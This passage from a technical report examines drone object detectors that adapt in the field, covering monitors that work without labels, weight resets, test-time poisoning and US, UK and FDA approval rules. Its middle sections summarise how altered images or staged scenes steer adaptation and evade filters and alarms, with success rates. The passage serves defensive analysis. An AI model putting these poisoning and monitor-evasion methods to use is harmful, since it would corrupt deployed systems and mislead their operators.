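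Neither risk is known exactly, so the monitor computes an upper bound U for the clear images and a lower bound L for the images met in use. It raises an alarm when

L > U + tolerance

For example, if a model makes errors on 20% of the clear images and the statistical margin is 3 points, U is 23%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm goes off once there is enough statistical evidence that the running error rate exceeds 28%.

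An ordinary confidence interval is valid for one check at a planned time. If a monitor checked such an interval after every batch, chance alone would eventually cause a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues use a confidence sequence, a wider interval that is valid at all times simultaneously. In their experiments, this limits the probability of a false alarm to 20%, however long the monitor runs. The guarantee assumes independent images, which consecutive video frames are not.

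To do without labels in use, the monitor replaces errors with the model's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the highest class probability. It counts an image as uncertain if this number exceeds a threshold. For the error rate, the lower bound before the statistical margin is

running risk ≥ share of images in use that are uncertain − share of clear images that are uncertain but correctly classified

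If the model is uncertain about 45% of the images in use, and 10% of the clear images were uncertain but correct, the bound is 35%. Subtracting a margin of 4 percentage points gives L = 31%, which would trigger the alarm.

Adaptation changes the model's confidence, so a threshold chosen at the start would soon be out of date. After every update, the monitor runs the new model on 1,000 labelled clear images and sets the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones. This adds computation, and the vehicle has to store the images. With 100 images instead of 1,000, the alarm came slightly later in one test and hardly changed in the others.

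### How well the alarm worked

Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor on four adaptation methods, including Tent and CoTTA, with a tolerance of 5 points. When they added strong noise to everyday photographs, it raised an alarm within 25 batches (fewer than 800 images) for every method. It also detected the rise in errors when classifiers trained on school portraits from 1930 to 1969 were tested on later ones. It raised no alarm on undamaged photographs or on satellite images from later years, where errors increased but remained within the tolerance.

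A simpler monitor that used uncertainty as a direct estimate of the error rate did much worse. It gave a false alarm for CoTTA on undamaged photographs and missed the problem in the portraits for every adaptation method.

Schirmer and colleagues made a model collapse by running Tent with a very high learning rate on mildly noisy images. After a few updates, the model assigned every image to the same class, and the alarm soon went off, despite a tolerance of 20 points. The alarm probably worked because it used labelled clear images. A collapsed model misclassifies nearly all of these too, so the best threshold marks almost everything as uncertain. Failure would be harder to detect in a model that still works on clear images but fails in fog.

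The lower bound assumes that the share of images in use that are uncertain but correct is no larger than the share of clear images that are uncertain but correct plus the share of images in use that are confident but wrong. Suppose a model is uncertain but correct on 30% of foggy images and 10% of clear ones. If it is confident but wrong on only 5% of the foggy images, the assumption fails, because 30% is more than 10% plus 5%, and the monitor may raise a false alarm. Checking the assumption requires true labels from the field. Schirmer and colleagues had them and found that the assumption held in nearly all their tests of adapting models.

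Confident errors never violate the assumption, but they can prevent the alarm from going off. If a model is wrong about 75% of images but uncertain about only 10%, the lower bound cannot exceed 10%. The alarm could therefore miss a failure like the Air Force program's without breaking the mathematical guarantee, which covers only false alarms.

The running average also delays detection. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 50%, and the limit is 15%. The running average reaches the limit after another 143 steps. With batches of 32 frames at 30 frames a second, that takes two and a half minutes, and the statistical margin lengthens the delay further. After 10,000 steps at 10%, reaching the limit would take 1,429 steps. Restarting the monitor before each flight would shorten the delay, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge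 that the delay may be too long where late detection is costly.

The method is also limited to classification. A classifier makes a prediction for every image, so every image has an uncertainty score. When fog hides a truck and a detector draws no box, there may be no score to count, so extending the monitor to detectors would require more than a new threshold.

### Resetting the weights

Another safeguard is to restore the original weights regularly, which does not require noticing the failure. Press and colleagues proposed RDumb in 2023 as a deliberately simple baseline for more elaborate methods. It runs ETA and restores the original model every 1,000 steps. The table shows accuracy in per cent on their long streams.

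| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| ETA with resets (RDumb) | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Each step used 64 images, so the interval between resets covers about 36 minutes of video at 30 frames a second, which is longer than many small drones can fly. A detector that updated on every frame would reset after 33 seconds. The right interval for a detector is unknown, and a user without labels cannot tune it in the field.

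A reset also discards useful adaptation. *SloMo-Fast* (2025) gives the example of a car that adapts to night, resets during the day and has to start again the next night. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reports that when conditions recurred, its method, PeTTA, beat resetting at every interval tested. But on the continuously changing streams, Sójka and colleagues found that PeTTA scored 13.4%, while RDumb, which resets, scored 37.0%.

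Lim and colleagues reset the model only when it seems close to collapse. They measure how strongly its predictions concentrate on a few classes and compare this with a moving average of earlier values. If the concentration is unusually high, they restore the layers nearest the output, and more layers when the excess is larger. These resets raised the accuracy of ROID, an existing adaptation method, from 12.5% to 22.2% on the hardest streams, while periodic resets raised it to 15.4%. On the easiest streams, accuracy was 49.9% without resets, 49.7% with periodic resets and 51.4% with triggered ones.

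A convoy of trucks also produces predictions concentrated on one class, and without labels the program cannot distinguish this from a collapsed model. Lim and colleagues argue that an unnecessary reset does little harm, and in one test more frequent resets improved accuracy even though some were unnecessary. Their main tests used 1,000 classes. A military detector may have only ten, with one far more common than the rest, so its predictions would look concentrated much more often.

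### Keeping a frozen copy

A frozen copy of the original model can act as the teacher during adaptation. In the usual design, each step averages a little of the student's weights into the teacher's, so the original weights' share shrinks. If the teacher's current weights make up 99.9% of each average, that share is 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000. Sójka and colleagues argue that averaging therefore delays the build-up of errors but does not prevent it.

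Freezing the teacher in four existing methods raised the average score of all four. With batches of 64, AdaContrast's average rose from 38.2% to 50.4% and RoTTA's from 38.1% to 46.1%. The student often became more accurate than its teacher, because the two networks see differently altered versions of each image. In the small-batch tests, three of the 20 results were still at least a point below the unadapted model's.

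Freezing the teacher can also prevent useful learning. On one stream of damaged photographs repeated 20 times, CoTTA scored 52.8% with a moving teacher and 35.4% with a frozen one. In another test, a very slowly moving teacher did better than a frozen one over 20 repetitions but much worse by 100. Users would have to know how long the model will run to choose between them.

The frozen copy can also run alongside the adapting detector as a check, though this adds a full detection pass to every frame. If their detections begin to differ on many objects, something has changed, but the difference does not show which model is right. In fog it may mean that the adaptation is working. Lim and colleagues measure such differences between classifiers' outputs, but use them to decide how strongly to protect earlier learning, not to raise an alarm. The copy is probably most useful in conditions where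 the original detector is known to work well. For instance, ActMAD performed worse than the unadapted detector in light fog after repeated changes in visibility, and a frozen copy would have let operators return to the original.

### Estimating a detector's accuracy from its boxes

Detectors locate objects as well as classify them, so they offer evidence of failure that classifiers do not. *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024) found that detectors tend to be more accurate when their boxes stay in place after some internal features are randomly removed. Checking this requires a second pass through the network.

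Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, avoid the second pass by using the overlapping candidate boxes that a detector normally discards. Their method, PCR, combines two scores. Reliability is high when confident final boxes have many other confident candidates around them. Consistency is high when low-confidence final boxes closely match the area covered by their candidates, which suggests that the detector keeps returning to a place where there is no object. Accuracy therefore tends to rise with reliability and fall with consistency:

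estimated accuracy = w₀ + w₁ · consistency + w₂ · reliability

Developers fit the three weights on labelled images with artificial damage, including fog and snow. Yoo and colleagues tested the estimate for four car detectors on ten undamaged image collections, each in turn, after fitting the weights on damaged images from the other nine. The detectors' average precision over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 ranged from almost 0 to about 40. PCR's typical error was 5.7 points, compared with 9.0 for the earlier stability check, and combining the two reduced the error to 5.2.

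In a test on one of the detectors, PCR's error in estimating AP50 was 10.2 points. That is accurate enough to notice that a detector has stopped working, but not to confirm a gain of two or three points from adaptation. The error also grew when the weights were fitted on more heavily damaged images.

These detectors were fixed, and each estimate covered one class. Adaptation may break the relationship between the scores and accuracy. For example, entropy minimisation can make a detector more confident in a cluster of false boxes, which would raise the reliability score and therefore the estimate. Developers would have to check the method on the adapting detector, including versions they had deliberately allowed to collapse.

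### A few true labels

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many labels from another model. Suppose a classifier's error rate on a large set without human labels is 30% when measured against the second model's labels. On a small set that people have also labelled, the error rate measured the same way is 28%, but the true rate is 34%. The second model's labels therefore understate the error rate by about 6 points, and the corrected estimate for the large set is 36%. With this correction, the method does not need Schirmer and colleagues' assumption about uncertainty.

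Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to small photographs and provided one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The true running risk crossed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only the labelled images did so at about step 800. The label-free monitor from Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm during the test. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the label-free monitor, which updates its threshold only when the model changes, because the classifier was fixed. Still, the test shows that even one label in 16 can be useful.

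By the time of the alarm, people would have labelled about 760 images. On a drone, an operator could provide labels during the flight if the video link worked, but would have to search whole frames, because checking only the boxes on the screen would reveal false detections but not missed vehicles. A program should also choose the frames at random, since operators would naturally check the ones that looked interesting.

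### Why an average can hide the loss of a rare class

Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of 800 cars, 180 trucks and 20 ambulances, making 100 errors in total. After adaptation, it classifies every ambulance as a truck, but its error rate on cars falls to 8%. It now makes 64 errors on cars, 18 on trucks and 20 on ambulances, or 102 in total. The overall error rate has risen by only 0.2 points, to 10.2%, which would not trigger an alarm with a tolerance of 5 points. Even without the improvement on cars, the rate would have risen only to 11.8%. A class that makes up less than 5% of the objects cannot trigger this alarm by itself, even if the model gets every example wrong.

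A separate monitor for each class would help only if the true classes were available. Without labels, it has to group objects by predicted class, so it counts ambulances misclassified as trucks with the trucks. Labelling a random sample is also a slow way to find the failure, because ambulances are so rare.

An armed force could instead park its own vehicles, including an ambulance, at known positions near the launch site. The drone would fly over them from several angles at the start of a mission, and the crew would compare the detector's boxes with the known positions. This would test detection of the rare class in the actual weather without anyone labelling new images. A second pass on the way back could show whether the model had changed during the flight, but only after operators had relied on it.

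## Whether an opponent can steer the adaptation

The failures described so far arise by accident, but an opponent could also cause them on purpose, because an adapting model learns from whatever its camera records. Researchers call this test-time poisoning and have shown that it works on image classifiers. The damage depends heavily on the adaptation method and on how much the attacker knows and controls. None of the attacks described below targeted a detector, so their relevance to drones is largely inferred.

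### How an altered image can affect others

An altered image can cause an adapting model to make errors on unaltered images as well. It can also fool a model with fixed weights, but the error ends with that image. In 2018, for example, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues made a classifier misread a real stop sign by putting stickers on it, but the classifier would still have read the next clean sign correctly.

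An opponent can steer the adaptation through the normalisation statistics. Suppose one filter's responses across a batch of ten images have a mean of 4 and a spread of 2. A car's edge with a response of 8 is then normalised to (8 − 4) / 2 = 2. If an opponent replaces one of the other images with one in which the filter responds at 24 everywhere, the mean rises to 6 and the spread to 6.3, so the car's edge is normalised to 0.3.

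If the model computes new statistics for every batch, an altered image does not affect the next batch. The damage lasts longer if the model keeps a running average of the statistics or has used the image to update its weights.

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, compared altering images in one batch with altering them in every batch. They used CIFAR-10-C, a set of small, artificially damaged photographs in ten classes, and altered 20% of the images in each affected batch. Tent's error rate on the untouched images was 28.1% with one affected batch and 35.7% when all were affected. For a method that keeps nothing between batches, the error rate rose from 31.0% to 35.3%. Tent's larger increase suggests that damage accumulates, but accumulation probably explains less than half of that increase.

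### Large losses from a few altered images

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, assumed an attacker who knows the model's current weights and can see the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might. In batches of 200 images from ImageNet-C, a set of damaged photographs in 1,000 classes, they altered ten images (5%) and made the model put another, unaltered image in a wrong class of their choice in 93% to 99% of attempts, depending on the adaptation method. On CIFAR-10-C, altering 5% of the images worked only about a quarter of the time, and they had to alter 20% to exceed a success rate of 80%.

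The attack could also lower overall accuracy. When Wu and colleagues altered 10% of the ImageNet-C images, Tent's error rate on the unaltered images rose from 45% to 75%. They also disguised the alterations as snow or fog among images that already showed such weather, so a person checking the input might not notice anything wrong. When these disguised images made up 10% of the input, the attack still succeeded in 64% to 84% of attempts. The US Army Research Laboratory's AI institute helped fund the study.

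*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) assumes a much less informed attacker, who knows which adaptation method is in use and has photographs similar to the training data but never sees the model's weights or outputs. Ten altered inputs cut a classifier's accuracy on clean photographs in 100 classes from 76.2% to 41.8%. The classifier used DUA, which gradually updates the model's normalisation statistics. Cong and colleagues stopped the updates before measuring accuracy, so the altered inputs had changed the model itself.

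That figure is an extreme case, because the model had processed only altered inputs before the test. When Cong and colleagues mixed about 20% altered inputs into the stream for Tent, accuracy fell by 3 to 12 points, and by 5 in artificial fog. The damage also wore off as the model processed ordinary images. After 500 of them, DUA's accuracy on blurred photographs was about 66%, whether the model had previously received 50 or 500 altered images. When 500 altered images came after the ordinary ones, accuracy was 44%.

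### An attacker with realistic limits

Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that these studies had exaggerated the danger. They reasoned that an outsider would not know the current weights of a model that keeps changing, and could not see other users' images or submit all the altered images before normal use began. In their tests, the attacker knows the original weights, submits images alongside other users and sees the model's answers only to its own images.

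Su and colleagues adapted earlier attacks to these limits and designed stronger attacks. The table gives the error rate, in per cent, on untouched CIFAR-10-C images. SAR and ROID are elaborate adaptation methods that filter or weight the images, and CoTTA uses a teacher model with averaged weights.

| Adaptation method | No attack | Attack of Wu and colleagues, limited | Strongest new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
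| None (fixed weights) | 43.8 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Tent | 19.7 | 26.0 | 73.9 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 18.9 | 45.2 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 17.8 | 19.1 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 17.7 | 18.1 |

The earlier attack lost most of its effect under these limits, as Su and colleagues had argued. But their own attack made Tent far worse than a model that never adapts, and EATA slightly worse. The other three methods kept most of their advantage over that model. Even when the altered images arrived in bursts, CoTTA's error rate rose only to 20.9%.

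These limits still favor the attacker. The attacker supplies half of all the images, according to Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), who followed the same protocol in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*. The attacks were also weaker without access to the model's answers. When Su and colleagues prepared them from the original weights alone, the highest error rate fell from 73.9% to 63.0% for Tent and from 45.2% to 23.8% for EATA.

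The comparison with fixed weights also favours adaptation because adapting more than halved the error rate on these badly damaged images. Detectors often gain much less from adapting, as with FogTTA in simulated fog, so even a small loss from poisoning could cancel the benefit.

### Errors only on marked objects

An attack that ruins accuracy on all images may be noticed. Nguyen and Nguyen studied a more selective attack, which makes the model misclassify only images that carry a mark chosen by the attacker, such as a small patch. The attacker knows the original weights but not the adaptation method, the updated weights or other users' images.

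When the attacker controlled half of each batch, the model put marked images in the attacker's chosen class about 90% of the time. The rate ranged from 88% to 97% on ImageNet-C and from 79% to 96% on CIFAR-10-C, depending on the adaptation method and the type of mark. The rate fell to about 60% when the attacker's share varied randomly between 10% and 50%, and to 38% when the share was mostly near 10%.

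The attacked model still predicted each class about as often as usual, so a monitor that checks for a sudden surge in one class would probably miss the attack. Schirmer and colleagues' alarm could also miss a few confident errors.

The attack is not fully hidden, however. Nguyen and Nguyen measured how often small changes to an image changed the model's prediction, and compared this with an unattacked model. On CIFAR-10-C, their attack shifted this measure more than a weaker rival did (21.1 against 18.1). A monitor could look for such shifts, but it would need a baseline for the model's normal behaviour in the same weather. The attack also requires the altered and marked images to be in the same batch, so the experiment does not show that a model would remain compromised for the rest of a flight.

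### Defences and their limits

Su and colleagues added several safeguards to plain entropy minimisation, including a confidence filter, weight averaging and random restoration, which returns a small share of the weights to their original values at each step. They tested these safeguards on CIFAR-10-C against two attacks, one using images that left the model very uncertain and the other using images that made it confidently wrong. The table shows error rates on images the attacker had not altered. Without an attack, the error rate was 19.7%.

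| Safeguards | Uncertain images | Confidently wrong images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 54.1 |
| Confidence filter | 35.9 | 46.2 |
| Filter and random image changes | 20.1 | 24.0 |
| Filter, image changes and weight averaging | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Random restoration alone | 50.7 | 29.7 |
| All of these | 20.3 | 20.4 |

The filter works poorly against images that the model gets wrong with high confidence, because they look like good training material. Park and colleagues found the same problem with two published filters. Altered images made up 20% of the batch before filtering and at least 15% afterwards.

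Combining the safeguards nearly eliminated the damage, but these attacks aimed to lower accuracy in general. Against the selective attack, CoTTA's weight averaging cut the success rate to about 13%, but a simple change to the attack raised the rate to about 41%. Nguyen and Nguyen had not designed that change specifically to defeat weight averaging.

MedBN makes the normalisation statistics harder to manipulate by replacing the mean with the median, the middle value. In the earlier example, the median stays close to 4 despite the altered image. The car's edge is still only about 0.6 after normalisation, because MedBN calculates the spread with an ordinary average. Park and colleagues also tried using a median for the spread, which gave strong protection but substantially reduced accuracy.

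In the MedBN paper's tests, the method cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 84% to 19% on CIFAR-10-C, with 20% of images altered, and from 98% to below 1% on ImageNet-C, with 10% altered. Without an attack, it raised the error rate by 0.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C and 2.9 on ImageNet-C. Its mathematical guarantee limits how far an attacker can move the median, but only if the attacker controls less than half of the values. Nguyen and Nguyen's attacker supplied half the images, just outside that range, and succeeded about 80% of the time against MedBN.

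Park and colleagues also tested segmentation, the task closest to detection in these studies. They adapted a network trained on Cityscapes to computer-generated street scenes, with one altered image in each batch of three. The attack changed the class of a chosen pixel in an untouched image in 69% of attempts, and MedBN reduced this to zero. When the attacker tried to lower accuracy everywhere, the average overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 25.4% to 17.1% without MedBN. With MedBN, the overlap under attack was 21.6%.

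*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) introduces SAFER, which makes four randomly altered copies of each image and compares their features with those of the original. It discards the version that agrees least with the others and averages the remaining predictions. Koziak and Guo tested it on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, with every image under attack. SAFER raised Tent's accuracy from 28% to 80%. Simple JPEG compression raised it to 76%, only 4 points less.

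These scores include the attacked images, so they reflect both how well the model resists being fooled directly and how well it resists being steered. When the attacker knew how SAFER worked, accuracy fell to between 6% and 18%. Processing five versions of each image also takes roughly five times the computing, which few small drones could spare.

Developers can also include attacked images in the original model's training. In tests by Cong and colleagues, this stopped 100 altered inputs from reducing accuracy, but it made the model less accurate overall and each training pass about 13 times slower. Wu and colleagues' more powerful attacker still succeeded in over 70% of attempts against such models when it altered 16% of the batch.

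### From a shared service to a drone's camera

In the attacks described above, the attacker submits image files to a shared service. A drone adapts to images from its own camera, so an opponent on the ground can influence those images only by changing the scene, for instance with decoys, paint, lights or smoke.

| What the attacker needs | Who assumes it | Whether a drone's opponent could have it |
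|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Su and colleagues; Nguyen and Nguyen | Possibly, from a captured drone |
| Current weights | Wu and colleagues | Very unlikely during a flight |
| Other images in the batch | Wu and colleagues | Only roughly, from knowing the terrain |
| The model's answers | Su and colleagues | Very unlikely |
| Exact control of pixel values | All four studies | No |

The attacker's biggest obstacle is that they cannot directly control the pixels the camera records. A pattern on the ground looks different to the camera depending on distance, viewing angle, light and motion blur, and may lose the small details that a digital attack depends on. Nguyen and Nguyen suggest that an attacker could put the mark on a real object, but they tested only marks added to image files. Eykholt's physical stickers fooled a fixed classifier, but that is easier than changing how a model treats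 later scenes.

However, an opponent facing a drone could influence a larger share of the images than most of these studies assume. A decoy that stays in view for ten seconds appears in all 300 frames at 30 frames a second. It may still barely change the normalisation statistics. If it covers 0.02% of the picture and a filter's response to it is 24 instead of the usual 4, the mean response rises only to 4.004. Smoke across half the picture could change the mean much more. But in self-training, every confident box can serve as a label, so even a small decoy could supply hundreds of wrong ones. This is an inference from how self-training works, not an experimental result.

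A test of whether an opponent had steered a detector would have to measure how the detector performs on later scenes without decoys. Mistaking a decoy for a tank would not by itself show that the model had changed, because a detector with fixed weights can make the same error.

The choice of method affects how long any damage lasts. VLOD-TTA resets after every image, so one scene cannot affect the next. Wu and colleagues exempt such single-image methods from their attack for this reason. DUA also processes one image at a time, but it carries its statistics forward, so earlier scenes can still affect later ones. An armed force could also let the detector adapt over friendly territory and freeze its weights before crossing to the opponent's side, where the weather will often be similar.

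Sharing updates between drones would increase the risk, because a scene staged for one drone could then affect the whole fleet. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) sets out a threat model for poisoning models that many devices adapt together.

### Poisoning images gathered before fielding

An opponent could also poison the unlabelled images that developers use to adapt a detector before it is fielded. If the opponent controls the area where developers collect the images, it may stage misleading scenes there. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, showed in 2021 that adding altered images to the unlabelled training data, in some cases as little as 0.1% of the dataset, could make a classifier mislabel a chosen image. He added the image files directly, which is easier than staging a scene and hoping that developers will use the footage.

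Developers have more time to check for manipulated footage than is available during a drone's flight. They can compare footage from several dates and sources, remove suspicious scenes and test the finished detector on labelled images. But ordinary test images would not reveal an error that appears only when an object carries a particular mark, and the error would be in every copy of the released model. *AutoDetect* (2025) covers how to detect poisoning attacks on military object detectors. Broader training with frequent releases carries a similar risk if it uses footage from the front, although human labelling offers some protection when annotators can recognise a decoy.

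## Whether a model that changes after fielding can be approved

A test measures the accuracy of one set of weights. Suppose an army approves a drone's detector because it finds 85% of the trucks in labelled night images. If the detector then updates itself on every frame, at 30 frames a second, it will go through 108,000 sets of weights in an hour's flight, and nobody will have tested the last one. Another drone that carries the same detector over different ground will end up with different weights. Both detectors may still find 85% of trucks, but the original test is no longer enough to show that they do.

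Every new release of a fixed detector also has new weights, but it stays the same long enough for someone to test it.

### Freezing, limiting or continuous testing

The strictest position is to freeze the weights and retest every release. One test then covers every copy in the fleet. After an incident, investigators can run the same weights on the recorded video and reproduce the error. But the detector can't adapt to new weather until the next release.

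Others would approve a limited range of changes in advance, because an adapting detector's starting weights and the algorithm that changes them are fixed. Testers can run this combination through many recorded flights and measure accuracy at the end of each one. If the detector still meets the standard after each of 59 independent flights, they can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 5% of similar flights, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. This calculation applies only to similar flights. It does not cover deliberate steering, because an opponent who stages scenes for the camera does not choose them at random.

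Supporters of continuous testing argue that any approval goes out of date, even if the weights never change. A frozen detector approved in summer is untested when the first snow falls. They would therefore keep measuring accuracy in service. This requires true labels or alarms that work without them, but existing alarms are slow and can miss errors the detector makes with high confidence. Frequent trials also cost money and take up range time. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends adapting test safety policies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, partly because uncrewed vehicles pose a different risk to human life.

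Armed forces can combine these positions, and US policy does.

### DoD Manual 5000.101

The most detailed US rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024. It governs operational testing, which checks whether a system works under realistic conditions, and live-fire testing, which covers how well it survives attack. The manual does not forbid learning in the field, and several of its requirements make sense only for systems that might do it.

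| Requirement in the manual | What it would involve for a detector that adapts in flight |
|---|---|
| Plans must make clear when, how and how often models train, including during test events | Recording which weights produced each test result |
| Testers must characterise unexpected behaviour as the system learns from its input | Measuring accuracy over long runs and changing weather |
| Program managers must set criteria that trigger new tests after fielding | Deciding how large a change in weights or conditions is acceptable |
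| Test organisations must enable timely detection of data drift | Noticing that incoming images no longer resemble those used in testing |
| They must support monitoring, such as automatic alerts and a return to earlier versions or safer modes | Keeping the original weights and normalisation statistics on board |
| Live-fire testing must include data poisoning | Staging misleading scenes, then measuring accuracy on later, ordinary ones |

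The rule about training during test events matters because adaptation can make a trial's overall result misleading. Suppose a trial presents 100 vehicles on each of three nights, and an adapting detector finds 70, 82 and 85 of them. The overall detection rate is 79%, but no version of the detector that flew had that rate. If the detector returns to its original weights before every mission, the 70% from the first night is the best guide to its detection rate at the start of a mission.

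Adaptation also widens the range of poisoning attacks that testers have to cover. The manual defines data poisoning as the manipulation of data used in training, validation or testing. A decoy that would only be an evasion attempt against a frozen detector may therefore also count as poisoning if the detector adapts using images of it.

Two passages in the manual are open to dispute. One describes test datasets as a way to assess the trained model "when intended learning is complete", but a detector that updates throughout its service never finishes learning. The other sets the manual's scope, which includes "adaptive algorithms" but focuses on supervised learning (training on labelled examples) and excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI". Test-time adaptation starts with a supervised detector and then trains it without labels, so a program office could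 argue that the manual covers it or that it does not.

The manual partly supports approval in advance, because it allows testers to examine a learning algorithm separately and tells them to consider that identical training inputs can produce different models. However, it sets no numerical limit on how far weights may move or how much accuracy may fall before a new test is due, so each program has to set its own.

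### Directive 3000.09 and "operating states"

For weapons, the main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). After initial operational testing, any change to a system requires "appropriate" checks that critical safety features have not degraded. The directive encourages the use of automated testing tools for these checks. It also requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new data, which suits frequent releases.

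One of the directive's rules is hard to apply to continuous learning. The Pentagon's test director can require additional testing of each new or revised "operating state", which the directive defines as a variable or vector that reflects the status of the system. The term probably refers to modes such as searching or tracking, but a network's weights also form a vector, so on a literal reading every update would create a new state to test. Testing every update would be impossible at 30 updates a second, so a program would need an agreed interpretation of the term before it fielded an adapting detector.

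Fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further action by an operator, generally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, operating environment or targets "substantially differ" from those the officials approved and so fall outside the scope of that approval. This wording already permits a kind of advance approval, because if the officials had reviewed a night adapter and its limits, later weights within those limits would arguably remain in scope. Adding an adapter to a weapon approved with fixed weights for daytime use would probably require a new review.

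Outsiders cannot easily judge how the Pentagon interprets "substantially". According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has said little about how it has applied the directive.

Many drones would avoid the senior review. If an armed drone's detector only suggests targets and an operator chooses among them, the directive classes the weapon as semi-autonomous, which exempts it from the senior review but not from the testing rules. An unarmed surveillance drone falls outside the directive, even if its detections later help someone aim artillery. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. That change would close much of this gap.

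### The 2025 testing guidebook

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is guidance for government testers who examine systems still in development. It explains why retesting after a change is harder for AI than for conventional software. Small changes in the input can alter a model's output, and its parameters seldom have a clear meaning, so testers cannot easily tell which results a change will affect. The guidebook adds that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from particular tests.

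It proposes involving testers from the beginning and continuing to validate learning systems after fielding. It also covers runtime assurance, a design in which a monitor switches from a complex component to a simpler, trusted one when something goes wrong. For a detector, the trusted component could be a frozen copy of the approved model, although deciding when to switch is hard.

### Fewer testers and a faster timetable

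In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office, which had issued the manual, cut from 94 staff to about 45, which would leave fewer people to apply these rules. The manual stayed in force. The Department of War (the Department of Defense's new name) lists it without amendments in *DoW Manuals & Publications*, which has entries up to July 2026. The Department of Defense (2026) has also released a companion guidebook on autonomous systems, dated September 2025.

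Larger changes began on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). President Trump gave the department 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews of it. Newer wording may therefore have replaced the 2023 text described above. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing AI for national security within 120 days, including methods for systems already in service.

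Another of its provisions requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier therefore could not send out new weights on its own. The government could approve a detector's own updates in advance, but if an opponent steered those updates with staged scenes, the result would arguably be a modification by an adversary. Read strictly, the provision would require strong protection against such poisoning before US forces could field any detector that adapts.

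Critics worry that the new timetable will shorten testing. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if the revised directive sped up fielding or shortened tests. He also warned that foreign opponents could manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents, a concern that applies especially to models that learn from their surroundings. Responsibility for the programs is also shifting. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reports that Hegseth ordered a new portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who will report directly to the Pentagon's leadership.

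### Britain and the law on new weapons

Britain's main policy is Joint Service Publication 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI. It covers AI throughout defence, so unlike the American directive it also applies to an unarmed drone's detector. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, dates version 1.1 to 13 November 2024 and summarises the British standard as "appropriate human oversight". Watching the operator's screen would not be enough oversight for an adapting detector, because an operator can check every box and still not know that the detector's weights changed ten minutes earlier, or that it has stopped finding one class of vehicle.

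Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions separately requires states to determine, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and of modifications to them.

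The article does not specify when a weapon that keeps learning becomes a new one. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to such reviews includes existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function. A detector that adjusts to darkness has the same function as before, so a lawyer could reasonably conclude that the original review still applies. But the review also depends on how well the weapon performs. If a weapon mistook one ambulance in 50 for a military truck in tests, and adaptation raised this to one in three, the test results would no longer describe it. It might then be unable to distinguish medical vehicles well enough for lawful use, even though its function had not changed.

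A practical solution is to include the limits on learning in the legal review. Lawyers would examine the worst performance those limits allow, and a detector that went outside them would need a new review. Testers would first have to measure how badly the detector can perform within the limits, which is harder than measuring its average accuracy.

Governments have discussed further rules on autonomous weapons in a UN expert group in Geneva since 2017. The group's 2023 report calls on states to limit, where necessary, the types of target such a weapon may engage, and the duration, area and scale of its operation. A draft text discussed in 2025 adds human judgement and control suited to the context, and that September 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of it. These limits affect adaptation indirectly. If a detector learns to label civilian lorries as military trucks, it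 in effect widens the types of target the weapon may engage, even though nobody changed the list of classes.

### Change plans for medical devices

Medical regulators have gone furthest with approval in advance. In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress created an exception for changes that the FDA has already authorised in a predetermined change control plan. The agency's December 2024 guidance for AI devices divides such a plan into three parts:

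1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
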